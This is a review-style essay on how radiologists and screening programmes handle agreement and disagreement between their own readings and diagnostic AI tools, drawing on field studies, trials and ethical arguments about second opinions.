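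In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tested whether pathology staff favour AI results that match their own mistakes, a form of confirmation bias. The 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated it again with the AI's figure on the screen. The AI was a real model, accurate on about half of the images and with substantial errors on the rest.

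Rosbach and colleagues then looked at images on which a participant was wrong by more than five percentage points both times. In one group, the AI was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the participant's first estimate. In the other, the AI's figure was further away. They modelled the final estimate as a weighted combination of the first estimate and the AI's figure.

| | AI close to the participant's wrong estimate | AI further away |
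|---|---|---|
| Weight of the participant's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of the AI's figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The participants were clearly more confident in wrong answers when the AI had made a similar error, but the AI's agreement may not have been the cause. Some images may look easier, which would make people more confident and bring their estimates closer to the AI's. The participants may also not have remembered what they had written two weeks earlier.

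The weights need even more caution. The analysis left out images where participants got nearly the right answer with the AI's help, and for the close group it kept only cases where the final estimate was wrong in the same direction as the first. That selection could itself make participants look more attached to an error they shared with the AI. When a participant's first estimate is close to the AI's, it is also hard to tell which one the participant followed in the final estimate.

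*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) suggests that agreement is only part of what makes readers confident. In the experiment, 20 participants from seven Dutch medical centres, mostly radiologists, each assessed seven CT scans for lung nodules. They read each scan alone, then saw the AI result and could revise their answers. All seven patients were known to have lung cancer, and the AI found at least one real nodule in every scan.

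The participants and the AI found exactly the same nodules in only 26 of 140 assessments. But participants' confidence in the nodules found rose in 75 assessments and fell in seven. They changed the number of nodules in 27 assessments, usually by adding some. Ewals and colleagues suggest that having the AI as an extra check gives readers a sense of safety, whether or not they agree with it.

The participants' accuracy improved much less than their confidence. They gave the correct follow-up advice in 94 of 140 assessments before seeing the AI result and 100 afterwards. Most participants found three of the seven scans difficult, and the AI result did little to help with them. Those three scans accounted for 41 of the 46 wrong answers beforehand and 37 of the 40 afterwards. The study was a simulation with few scans, so it can't show how often radiologists become more confident in a wrong answer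 in practice.

### Why false confirmations go unnoticed

Clinicians have a reason to look at an image again when the AI disagrees with them, but not when it agrees. If the clinician and the AI both wrongly suspect cancer, further tests can reveal the mistake. If both miss a cancer, the patient goes home with a normal result, and the record shows that the AI agreed.

The error may surface much later, in another department. In the American mammography study, half of the 18 missed cancers were found more than 239 days after the screening. Eight were lumps that could be felt, and one showed up by chance on a chest CT. By then, the radiologist may have read thousands of other mammograms. Unless someone reopens the old images and the AI result, the radiologist won't learn that the software had wrongly confirmed the reading.

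Experience doesn't solve this problem. Radiologists in the Thai interviews said they had learned where the AI often goes wrong and checked those findings more carefully. But they could learn this only from errors they had recognised. A radiologist who regularly dismisses false marks on ECG leads will get better at dismissing them, but will learn nothing about the faint nodules that both they and the AI miss.

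Reviewing only disagreements also fails to catch errors that the readers and the AI share. The review panel in the British GEMINI study could catch cancers that the AI had flagged and the readers had missed, but not cancers that they had all missed.

### When it is reasonable to stop

Readers have limited time, and it is often sensible to stop when the AI agrees with them. In the American mammography study, the AI rated 14,984 examinations as low risk. Radiologists missed a cancer in eight of them, or about 1 in 1,900. Reading them all again at the Norwegian median of 25 seconds would take about 104 hours. If only a fifth to a quarter of the missed cancers were visible, as earlier reviews of interval cancers suggest, the second reading would find about two. It would also raise new false alarms and take time that could go to women whose mammograms looked suspicious to either the radiologist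 or the AI.

Most of that safety came from the rarity of cancer and the radiologists' own reading, and the AI added a little. The radiologists missed about 0.7 cancers per 1,000 across all 24,427 examinations, and about 0.5 per 1,000 among the examinations the AI rated low risk.

Stopping is harder to justify when the patient was already likely to have the disease before the scan. Suppose a patient's symptoms are so suggestive that the risk is still 20% after the radiologist's negative reading. With the 88% sensitivity and 86% specificity from the worked example, a negative AI result would lower the risk to about 3% if the AI's misses were unrelated to the radiologist's. If the AI also missed 60% of the cases that the radiologist missed, the risk would still be about 15%.

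For such a patient, it makes more sense to look for evidence the AI did not have, such as an older scan, another view or the patient's history. The Thai radiologists cited tuberculosis as a disease for which the history matters, and warned that an AI result reached without it can be falsely reassuring.

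## How clinicians examine an AI result that contradicts them

When an AI result contradicts the initial reading, the clinician can accept the AI result, ignore it, or re-examine the image to decide which reading is more likely to be right. Re-examining the image takes time, and the software rarely shows the reason for its result. Two field studies, one American and one German, looked at how radiologists handle these contradictions in daily work. Radiologists today face much the same choices, although the tools in those studies are now old.

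### Three departments at one hospital

Lebovitz and colleagues began ten months of fieldwork in January 2019 at the American teaching hospital where chest radiologists felt relieved when the software found nothing. They observed 40 radiologists in the chest, breast and children's imaging departments for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 cases (not all of which involved AI), and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists often taught students while they worked and explained their reasoning aloud, so the researchers could record doubts that would not appear in a report.

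Each of the three departments had its own AI tool. All three tools used neural networks, had performed well in published tests and provided no explanation with their results. The radiologists formed an initial reading before looking at the AI result, which usually differed from theirs in every department. The chest and breast tools mostly marked spots that the radiologist had not, though they sometimes didn't mark a spot that worried the radiologist. The bone-age tool's result roughly matched the radiologist's in about a third of cases.

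Chest radiologists examined these disagreements most closely. They zoomed in on the marked area of the CT scan and scrolled through the neighbouring slices to tell a nodule, which ends abruptly, from a blood vessel, which continues from one slice to the next. They changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density, and opened older scans to see whether it had changed. They used the same techniques when searching for nodules themselves. Lebovitz and colleagues call this AI interrogation, which means examining the image and other evidence to work out why the AI gave its result and whether to accept it.

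A radiologist identified as Dr. T had finished his reading when the AI tool marked three possible nodules that he had not flagged. The marks puzzled him, so he examined each one. He rejected one and added the other two to his findings, so his final reading differed from both his initial reading and the AI result. Another radiologist, Dr. F, quickly traced two unexpected marks to bits of bone protruding into the chest, and felt more confident about the report after rejecting them.

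Chest radiologists came to depend on checking the AI results. When the results for one scan failed to load, Dr. V messaged the technician, then phoned, and worked on another case while she waited. When she learned that the service was down, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote the report without the AI results. She said the tool occasionally picked up something she had looked at and ignored.

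A group of breast radiologists usually glanced at their AI tool's marks and dismissed them as false alarms. Each radiologist read the images of more than 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes per case. The tool put a star on a possible mass, a triangle on suspicious calcifications (tiny flecks of calcium) and a plus sign where it found both. Dr. C couldn't see why it had marked some calcifications and not others that looked identical. The radiologists also disregarded the absence of a mark. Dr. I said that if something worried them, they couldn't cancel a biopsy just because the software classed it as normal.

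In one case, a woman might have avoided extra tests if the clinician who read her mammogram had given weight to a missing AI mark. The clinician, a colleague of Dr. L, had called her back for more imaging because of a lesion. A week later, Dr. L noticed that the AI had not marked the lesion on the original mammogram. She then reviewed the new images and judged the area benign. Lebovitz and colleagues say such outcomes were not uncommon. But they had no long-term follow-up, so nobody knew whether the benign reading was correct. Trusting missing marks would also cause some women with cancer to miss tests they needed.

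Radiologists reading bone-age X-rays tried to understand why the software disagreed with them, but had little information to help them. A bone-age reading estimates how mature a child's skeleton is, and is usually done because growth or puberty is late. The radiologist compares an X-ray of the hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The software gave its own estimate in years and months and entered it in the report.

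Dr. D judged one boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9, while the tool put it closer to 10. She wanted to find out why, but could only look again at the same X-ray and the same textbook. She found nothing new and kept her original answer. Another time, she and a colleague wondered whether the tool was relying on the wrist bones, which they weighted less than the finger bones. Neither of them knew. The underlying algorithm could have mapped the areas that most influenced each estimate, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

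Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest radiologists' approach "engaged use" because these radiologists related the AI result to their own reading and were willing to change their minds. In "unengaged use", clinicians accept or ignore the result without doing this. The researchers place the other two departments in this second group and argue that such use is close to automation, even though a person signs the report. That description fits clinicians who accept results unexamined, but not a radiologist who ignores every mark, because that radiologist is reading alone. Some quick dismissals also relied on work the radiologist had already done. Dr. Z, for example, rejected a mark on a mass because she had already seen the mass in images from a couple of years earlier.

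### How much the two accounts agree

An earlier report on the same fieldwork, *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), partly differs from the 2022 account. It drew on just over 500 readings, about a third of which involved AI. In the 2019 report, chest and breast radiologists both paused briefly over the AI's marks and rarely changed their readings, whereas in the 2022 account chest radiologists regularly updated theirs. The 2019 report also describes some senior radiologists skipping the marks when they were in a hurry, while trainees checked them more consistently. In the 2022 account, senior and junior radiologists used the tools similarly.

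The later account is based on more observation, which is a reason to prefer it. But neither account gives the number of chest readings that changed after the radiologist saw the AI result, so the contrast between the departments depends on how the researchers interpreted their notes.

In the 2019 report, radiologists changed the AI's bone age estimate in more than 68% of cases, by anything from one month to two and a half years. Some of these disagreements hardly mattered. The textbook uses whole years, so some radiologists overruled any estimate that included months. In one case, the radiologist's answer was 19 years and the AI's was 17 years and 4 months, but both were within the normal range for the patient. This may help explain how the tool could match radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of published test cases even though they often disagreed with its age estimates.

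The software's influence could also be less obvious. One radiologist reported a bone age of 13 years and 4 months as her own reading. When Lebovitz asked how she had arrived at it, she said she had probably been giving ages to the month since the AI started doing so. She had adopted the tool's precision without any new evidence that she could see such small differences.

### Why the departments differed

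Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that clinicians are more likely to examine an AI result closely if the tool reduces their doubt, if they have time, and if they have other evidence to look at.

The tools' effect on radiologists' doubt best fits what happened in the three departments. Chest radiologists worried most about missing a nodule, and their tool pointed out possible nodules. Breast radiologists also feared missing something, but they worried more about whether a visible abnormality was cancer, and an unexplained star or triangle did little to help them decide. Bone-age readers had considered their task straightforward until the software began to contradict them.

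Time pressure alone explains less. It was severe in the breast department, but chest radiologists were also overloaded and still spent extra time on the marks. "It's worth the extra time in my mind," said Dr. F. Clinicians seem to weigh the time against what they expect to gain. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about software that detects bleeding in the brain, asked whether the time spent reviewing false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits. Neuroradiologists were more likely than other radiologists to say that it did, perhaps because specialists expect less help from the software. However, the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and the answers are opinions rather than measured times.

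The available evidence also affected how well clinicians could investigate a disagreement, but having more of it didn't ensure that they would. A chest radiologist has a stack of slices, adjustable contrast and often an older scan, whereas a bone-age reader has one X-ray and a reference book. Yet breast radiologists who had three-dimensional images, earlier mammograms and sometimes ultrasound or MRI still dismissed most of the AI's marks.

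The study can't separate these explanations, because the departments differed in all of these ways at once and also used different software. The breast tool may have raised too many false alarms. Its users had spent years checking marks that turned out to be wrong, so ignoring the next one was reasonable. Ignoring a mark would be harder to defend with a tool that rarely raises false alarms, like the one Swedish staff described to Nilsen and colleagues.

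The study also doesn't show that interrogation made the chest radiologists more accurate. Nobody established whether the two nodules Dr. T added were real. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that clinicians who routinely adopt AI results after engaging with them may reproduce the software's errors. Agreement doesn't always increase with engagement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, the study of software for detecting lung clots, found the most agreement at moderate levels of engagement and more disagreement at both low and high levels.

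### Belief in one's own ability

The American study compared departments with different tools. At a German university hospital, radiologists reacted very differently from one another to a single tool, software for assessing strokes. A research team spent two days there in autumn 2017, almost two years after the hospital had introduced the software, and interviewed 14 radiologists, from assistant physicians to chief physicians.

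The software analysed CT scans of the brain and gave a score from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning no visible damage from a new stroke. It also coloured the areas it classified as damaged. Most radiologists decided whether the patient was having a stroke before they consulted the software, because treatment is urgent and they felt the software took too long. They used it mainly afterwards, when writing a detailed report on which parts of the brain the stroke had affected.

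The researchers linked the radiologists' reactions to their diagnostic self-efficacy, which is a clinician's belief in their ability to diagnose correctly across cases. This differs from confidence about one scan, since an expert may be unsure about a blurred image without doubting their general ability.

| Diagnostic self-efficacy | What the radiologist did | Response to disagreement | Resulting use |
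|---|---|---|---|
| Low to medium | Sought information from the AI to settle doubts ("sensedemanding") | Rechecked both their own reading and the AI result | Used it more and more |
| Medium to high | Tested the AI and taught colleagues about its errors ("sensegiving") | Rejected the result quickly | Kept using it superficially, but recommended it to less experienced colleagues |
| High | Argued that diagnosis should rely on human skill ("sensebreaking") | Rejected the result and recalled earlier errors | Used it very little or stopped |

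One assistant physician in the first group refused to copy a score into a report without understanding it. A chief physician in the second group, who had seen many strokes, did not let the software influence any decisions but thought it could prompt a beginner to look more closely. Another assistant physician, with seven years in radiology, saw no need for feedback from software they considered rarely right, although the hospital had found it fairly accurate in its own tests.

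The pattern is plausible, but 14 interviews are thin evidence for it. The researchers judged each person's self-efficacy partly from the interview, which was also the main evidence for how that person used the AI. One participant chose 7 out of 10 on the confidence questions, but the researchers classed this person's self-efficacy as low because of other remarks. A single visit also can't show whether high self-efficacy led radiologists to reject the tool or repeated disagreements with the tool had raised their self-efficacy. The researchers suggest that seeking information from the AI gradually increases a radiologist's self-efficacy, but they offer this as a proposition for others to test.

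The study did not measure whose diagnoses were better, so the radiologists who ignored the AI may have been right to do so. But a radiologist who rejects every disagreement treats an unexpected flag and a missing one alike, although they differ in strength as evidence. The software had a sensitivity of about 50% and a specificity of 90–95%, so it was five to ten times as likely to flag damage when there was some as when there was none. A result with no flag was about half as likely when there was damage as when there was none. An unexpected flag was therefore a good reason to look again, but a missing flag was a weak reason to dismiss damage that the radiologist could see.

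### Learning a tool's usual mistakes

After enough disagreements, clinicians begin to recognise a tool's typical errors. The German radiologists knew that their software sometimes misidentified an old stroke as a new one, an error they could often catch from the patient's history. They had also traced some errors to particular shades of grey on the scan, and double-checked any result that depended on areas with those shades.

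The Thai radiologists whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed had similar habits with newer software, which repeatedly marked nipple shadows, ECG leads and bone as abnormalities on chest X-rays. One radiologist said she tried to understand why a mark had appeared. Radiologists also wanted a quick way to report recurring mistakes to the developers from the reading screen.

Knowing a tool's usual mistakes saves time, but it can also make a clinician too quick to dismiss a mark. A small nodule may lie where a nipple shadow often appears. It is safer to treat the known mistake as a possible explanation and check it, perhaps by looking for a matching shadow on the other side or comparing an older film. This knowledge can also go out of date, since a new version of the tool may make different errors.

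Some clinicians reject or accept the AI's result without checking it. One of the Thai radiologists said certain colleagues ignore the AI because they believe it can never be better than they are. Another said some doctors are afraid to argue with it and accept its result even when it is wrong. Both were describing other people, so their accounts don't show how common either habit is. The AI specialists in the study thought too little trust was more common than too much.

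### Whether clinicians need the AI's reasons

Two colleagues who disagree about a scan can ask each other why. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Critical Engagement* that clinicians benefit from doing something similar with AI. They use "critical engagement" to mean that a clinician assesses why the AI made its recommendation, considers how those reasons affect their own judgment, and then decides whether to change that judgment.

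In one example, a doctor favours one treatment while the AI recommends another. The doctor sees that the AI's recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, investigates, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. She changes her mind for a reason she can explain and use again with later patients. If the AI had made a false connection with the patient's ethnicity, she could have spotted the mistake and kept to her original plan.

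A doctor faces a dilemma when an AI known to be more accurate than doctors contradicts her and she doesn't know its reasons. If she keeps to her own judgment, she knowingly chooses the option less likely to be right. If she defers to the AI, she abandons her judgment without knowing what was wrong with it, and she will struggle to account for the decision. Lim and colleagues cite the philosophers Kempt and Nagel, who say that such a disagreement is not resolved but "merely decided" in favour of one side.

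At the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, the published results for the AI tools did not settle the radiologists' doubts, because an accuracy figure for thousands of patients doesn't show whether the AI is right about a particular scan. A leader of AI research there said there was no need to explain anything as long as users could see that the tool worked well. This view has some merit, because doctors rely on much that they can't explain, and a well-reasoned diagnosis doesn't help a patient if it is wrong.

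In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) found support for both views among Swedish breast radiologists. They sent an online survey to the 105 members of the national breast imaging society in late 2021, and 47 replied. The radiologists rated how much different kinds of information would help them decide whether to trust an AI assessment.

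| Information | Said it would help to a high or somewhat high degree |
|---|---|
| How the system continues to learn after installation | 83% |
| Which data the developers trained it on | 77% |
| What in the image caused the risk score | 74% |
| What would have to be different for another score | 60% |
| The underlying code or algorithms | 36% |

Some respondents commented that radiologists shouldn't need to consider such details once a system has been certified as a medical device. One pointed out that few radiologists understand the physics and algorithms behind an MRI scan. The comparison is imperfect because an MRI scanner produces an image without offering an interpretation that could contradict the radiologist's.

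The survey is better evidence of what radiologists want than of what would help them. Almost half of the respondents had never used AI at work. Respondents could also say yes to more information without having to spend time reading an explanation for every mammogram. Högberg and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear how thoroughly radiologists are supposed to review AI results.

Performance figures would be more useful if they covered disagreements separately. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with brittle bones. When at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right in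 76 of 86 instances, though a group that size is harder to outperform than a single reader. A clinician who knew such a figure for their own hospital could better judge how seriously to take a disagreement. In *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, radiologists' confidence in AI was highest, averaging 9.3 out of 10, when someone had tested it on local data.

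An AI's explanation can be ambiguous or misleading. Lim and colleagues discuss an imaginary AI that recommends palliative care over chemotherapy partly because the patient plays badminton. The badminton may be a clue to an active lifestyle or a quirk of the training data, and a clinician can't tell which from the explanation alone. They also warn against adding a language model that invents plausible justifications for another system's decisions, which they compare to a doctor hiring a skilled rhetorician to defend every decision, including the bad ones. An explanation helps only if it closely reflects how the system reached its answer and the clinician can understand it.

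Current tools often fall short of this. A heatmap shows where the software found something suspicious, but not why it was suspicious. One of the Thai study's AI specialists added that a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place. Newer systems, such as the CT model tested by Myronenko and colleagues, can write out their reasoning, but that test didn't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the draft report.

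Clinicians can also settle some disagreements without any explanation from the AI. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies, summarises the work of Lebovitz and colleagues as showing that explanations are necessary but not sufficient for clinicians to engage with AI. The claim that they are necessary doesn't fit the chest department, where radiologists engaged closely with a tool that gave no explanations. They didn't need to know why the software had circled a spot, because they could tell from the scan whether it was bone, a blood vessel or a nodule.

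That works when the AI result points to a place in the image. A bone age or an overall risk score gives the clinician no such place to check, so the AI's reasons are more useful there. Dr. D said that if the software was relying on the wrist bones, she and her colleagues might disagree with it. A map of which bones influenced the estimate would have given her a specific reason to reject it or led her to recheck the finger bones.

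## How disagreements are settled in routine care

At the hospitals described so far, the radiologist who read the scan also decided whether to follow the AI. Breast screening programmes often have set rules for disagreements. The software may require the reader to look again, or a panel may discuss the case. Records from both settings cover thousands of disagreements, but they are weaker evidence about whether the reader or the AI was right.

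### When one radiologist decides

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), tracked 117,063 CT scans that 389 radiologists read at an American hospital system between 2012 and 2024. Doctors had ordered all the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung arteries. The hospital system's eight sites introduced AI clot-detection software in stages between August 2019 and July 2022, and AI results were available for 53,880 of the scans.

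When the software found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the worklist and showed an orange alert with a preview of the key image. For the typical radiologist, though, more than 99% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so in practice the alert was a check on a reading that had already begun.

On average, radiologists accepted 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. These percentages differ mainly because the AI gave about eight times as many negative results as positive ones. The two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common, since in every 10,000 scans there were about 174 on which only the AI reported a clot and 157 on which only the radiologist did. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take the gap in percentages as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but only about one scan in ten showed a clot, so a radiologist who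 never looked at the AI would also agree with most of its negative results.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They diagnosed a clot in 2–3% of the scans that the AI marked negative, and this share hardly changed.

The fall could be due to learning, if radiologists found out what happened to patients whose scans the AI had flagged and realised that it was usually right. It could also be automation bias, if they had stopped checking the flags carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage radiologists to go along with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and legal liability.

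The rejection rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans and is right about 88 of them. One radiologist rejects only the 12 false alarms, while another accepts all the false alarms and rejects 12 real clots. Both reject 12% of the flags. To distinguish learning from automation bias, specialists would have to reread a sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI result. If the flags that radiologists had stopped rejecting were mostly real clots, that would suggest learning, whereas mostly false alarms would suggest automation bias. Some of the fall may also reflect a change in which radiologists were included in the averages, since five of the eight sites introduced the software after 2019.

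### Differences between radiologists

Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results and others rejected almost none. This suggests that a patient's diagnosis could depend on who was on duty, although the extremes are partly due to chance. The median radiologist read five or six of these scans a month, which would mean about seven positive AI results a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting each one, about 1 in 11 would still reject at least three of the seven.

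Female radiologists rejected 12% of positive results and male radiologists 18%, while experience made no clear difference. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided the radiologists into four groups by how often they moved the pointer over the key image before signing the report, which the software logged.

| Average share of alerts on which radiologists in the group hovered over the key image | AI positives they accepted |
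|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

They suggest that the first group ignored the alerts and trusted their own reading, while the last group examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject it. They describe the third group's level of use as a possible "sweet spot". That holds only if agreeing more often made radiologists more accurate, which the study did not measure. The cause may also run the other way, because a radiologist who already doubts an alert has more reason to open the image. The logs can't show which explanation is right, because they record every hover as one minute, whether it was a glance or a careful look.

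### What happened on the next scan

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also examined follow-up scans. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The published percentages imply that only 74 of these patients had a disagreement on their first scan.

| Result of the second scan | Only the radiologist had found a clot on the first scan | Only the AI had found a clot on the first scan |
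|---|---|---|
| Both found a clot | 7 | 8 |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 15 | 1 |
| Only the AI found a clot | 0 | 0 |
| Neither found a clot | 26 | 17 |
| Total | 48 | 26 |

The radiologist was not necessarily wrong about the 26 patients in the first column whose second scan was clear, because a radiologist's diagnosis usually leads to treatment. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe blood thinners as the standard treatment for pulmonary embolism, and a treated clot may have dissolved by the next scan. Even among returning patients in whom the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36%.

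The second column is just as ambiguous. The 17 clear scans may mean that the AI had raised false alarms, or that small clots had disappeared without treatment. The eight patients in whom both later found a clot may have had it all along or developed a new one.

Patients who return for another scan are also unusual, since doctors are more likely to repeat a scan when someone is still unwell or the diagnosis is in doubt. About 9% of patients returned when only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot, compared with 3.5% when neither the radiologist nor the AI had found one.

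Death rates don't help much either. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged after the software arrived, although the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%. The patients had also changed, with the emergency department's share of scans growing from 56% to 75%.

### A safety net for mammograms read as normal

In German breast screening, as in Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference.

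*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study that added AI to this procedure at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one reader used the AI viewer for 260,739 women, and neither reader used it for another 201,079.

The software tags the least suspicious mammograms as normal in the worklist and has a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a reader calls one of these normal, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and the reader has to accept or reject it. Readers can therefore make an initial reading before they see the mark. The AI still has some influence on that reading, though, because readers can see when it hasn't tagged a mammogram as normal.

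The study recorded disagreements in both directions.

| | AI highly suspicious, reader had called it normal | AI normal, at least one reader suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 2,233 alerts shown | 8,032 consensus conferences |
| Alerts that the reader accepted | 1,077 | Not applicable |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |

Readers accepted nearly half of the alerts. More than a third of the women then recalled had cancer, compared with about 1% of those recalled despite a normal tag. The 204 cancers found after accepted alerts made up 12% of all those found in the AI group.

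Eisemann and colleagues say that the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may overstate the benefit, since each alert depended on one reader's verdict and the other reader might have flagged some of the same women. After statistical adjustment, the overall detection rate was still higher in the AI group, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without AI, while recall rates were similar.

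The adjustment was necessary because readers chose when to use the software. Some read the mammograms tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Much of the extra cancer detected was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never become dangerous, so finding more of it does not always benefit the woman.

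The biggest gap in the evidence is whether readers were right to reject the 1,156 alerts, some of which may have been cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine these cases after two to three years of follow-up, when any missed cancers would have had time to appear.

### How panels treat flags from AI

In PRAIM, the AI's flag sent a woman to the consensus conference only if a radiologist accepted it. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that ran from April 2021 to June 2022, two radiologists and the AI assessed the mammograms, and a flag from any one of them, including the AI, led to a consensus discussion. Of 54,991 women, about 5,500 had their mammograms discussed and 1,348 were recalled.

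In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared how the panels handled flags from different sources. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of women recalled after discussion |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 4.6% |
| One radiologist alone | 14.2% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% |
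| Two radiologists | 57.2% |
| AI and two radiologists | 82.6% |

Panels were about three times as likely to recall a woman when one radiologist had flagged her mammogram as when only the AI had. They also gave more weight to flags from two radiologists than to flags from one radiologist and the AI. This may be because a radiologist can point to a finding and defend it at the meeting, but nobody does that for the AI's flags.

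Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* quotes Dembrower and colleagues as saying that, among recalled women, the cancer yield was several times higher when the AI had made the initial flag. If the yield was at least three times as high for AI-only flags, those flags led on average to at least as many cancer diagnoses as flags from one radiologist, with far fewer recalls. The panels may still have been right to be sceptical if most AI-only flags were false alarms.

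This pattern may reflect panels that were good at picking out the AI's correct flags, or panels that required such strong evidence for recall that they dismissed other women with cancer. Recall and yield figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because the yield doesn't include cancers in women sent home without further tests. Telling them apart would also require counting the cancers later found in those women.

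The German results suggest that a radiologist's support for an alert affects whether the woman is recalled. When a reader accepted a safety-net alert, the programme recalled the woman in 50% of cases, compared with 36% of all consensus cases in the AI group. But readers had already rejected more than half of the alerts, so the panels saw the more convincing ones. Across all the alerts shown, including those that readers rejected, the recall rate was 24%.

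### Who should decide

Leaving the decision to the reader is the quickest arrangement, and it may be the only option when a single radiologist is on duty. It works best when the reader can check the AI's finding on the image, as chest radiologists did with suspected nodules. But if the reader dismisses a disagreement too quickly, nobody else sees it.

A compulsory second look addresses this with fairly little extra work. In PRAIM, alerts appeared for fewer than 1 in 100 women. Examinations in the safety-net group took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for those that the AI had rated neither normal nor highly suspicious. The rule also leaves a record of every alert that a reader rejects, which a programme can later compare with cancer diagnoses. But the reader who looks again is the one who called the mammogram normal, and may defend that decision instead of reconsidering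 it.

A third person brings a fresh judgment but takes more staff time. The British GEMINI study used a panel of senior readers for cases that only the AI had flagged. *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, a paper from the vendor DeepHealth, describes an American workflow that sends possible missed findings to a breast imaging expert after the first radiologist has read the mammogram with AI. The expert reviews only selected cases, but like any review of disagreements, this can't catch errors that the radiologist and the AI share.

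Programmes could also let the AI clear some mammograms without a radiologist. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. The researchers proposed that the AI read every examination first and that a radiologist read only those it rated high risk. On past examinations, this approach would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. It saves more time than a disagreement rule, but many women would have no human reader who could disagree with the AI.

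Eisemann and colleagues modelled a similar arrangement in Germany, in which nobody read the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. The programme would have avoided the 1,905 recalls in the right-hand column of the PRAIM table but missed the 20 cancers that human readers caught in those mammograms. Adjusted detection would still have been higher than in the group without AI, because of the cancers that the safety net helped to find. A programme could keep the safety net and still have people read the mammograms tagged as normal.

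### When the AI's disagreement calls for another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue on ethical grounds for a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor must get a second opinion from another doctor if an AI contradicts the first doctor's diagnosis. If the AI agrees, the doctor can go ahead.

Their argument begins with disagreements between doctors. Two doctors with similar expertise and the same evidence should give each other's opinions as much weight as their own, so a disagreement should make both less confident. They can settle it by comparing reasons. The doctor in charge may still reject the colleague's opinion, but must explain why.

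When an AI contradicts a diagnosis, the doctor faces the same pressure as when a colleague disagrees, but can't resolve the disagreement in the same way. The doctor can't ignore the AI, because its purpose is to check the diagnosis, but can't argue with it, and the AI can't take responsibility for a mistake. Kempt and Nagel conclude that the doctor needs another person who can give reasons and share the responsibility.

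Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who offers a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before explaining it. They argue that the doctor shouldn't simply adopt that diagnosis, since the colleague can no longer answer for it. The comparison is strongest when the AI gives an unexplained risk score or bone age. It is weaker when the AI marks a spot on a scan, because a radiologist who looks there may see a nodule and then have their own reason to report it. Kempt and Nagel partly allow for this by limiting their argument to systems that produce a diagnosis and excluding tools that only supply extra information.

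In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that agreement needs justification too. A doctor and an AI can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and the doctor can't ask the AI which it was. They argue that if an unexplained disagreement calls for another doctor, so does an unexplained agreement. Every case would then need a second human opinion, and the AI would save no time.

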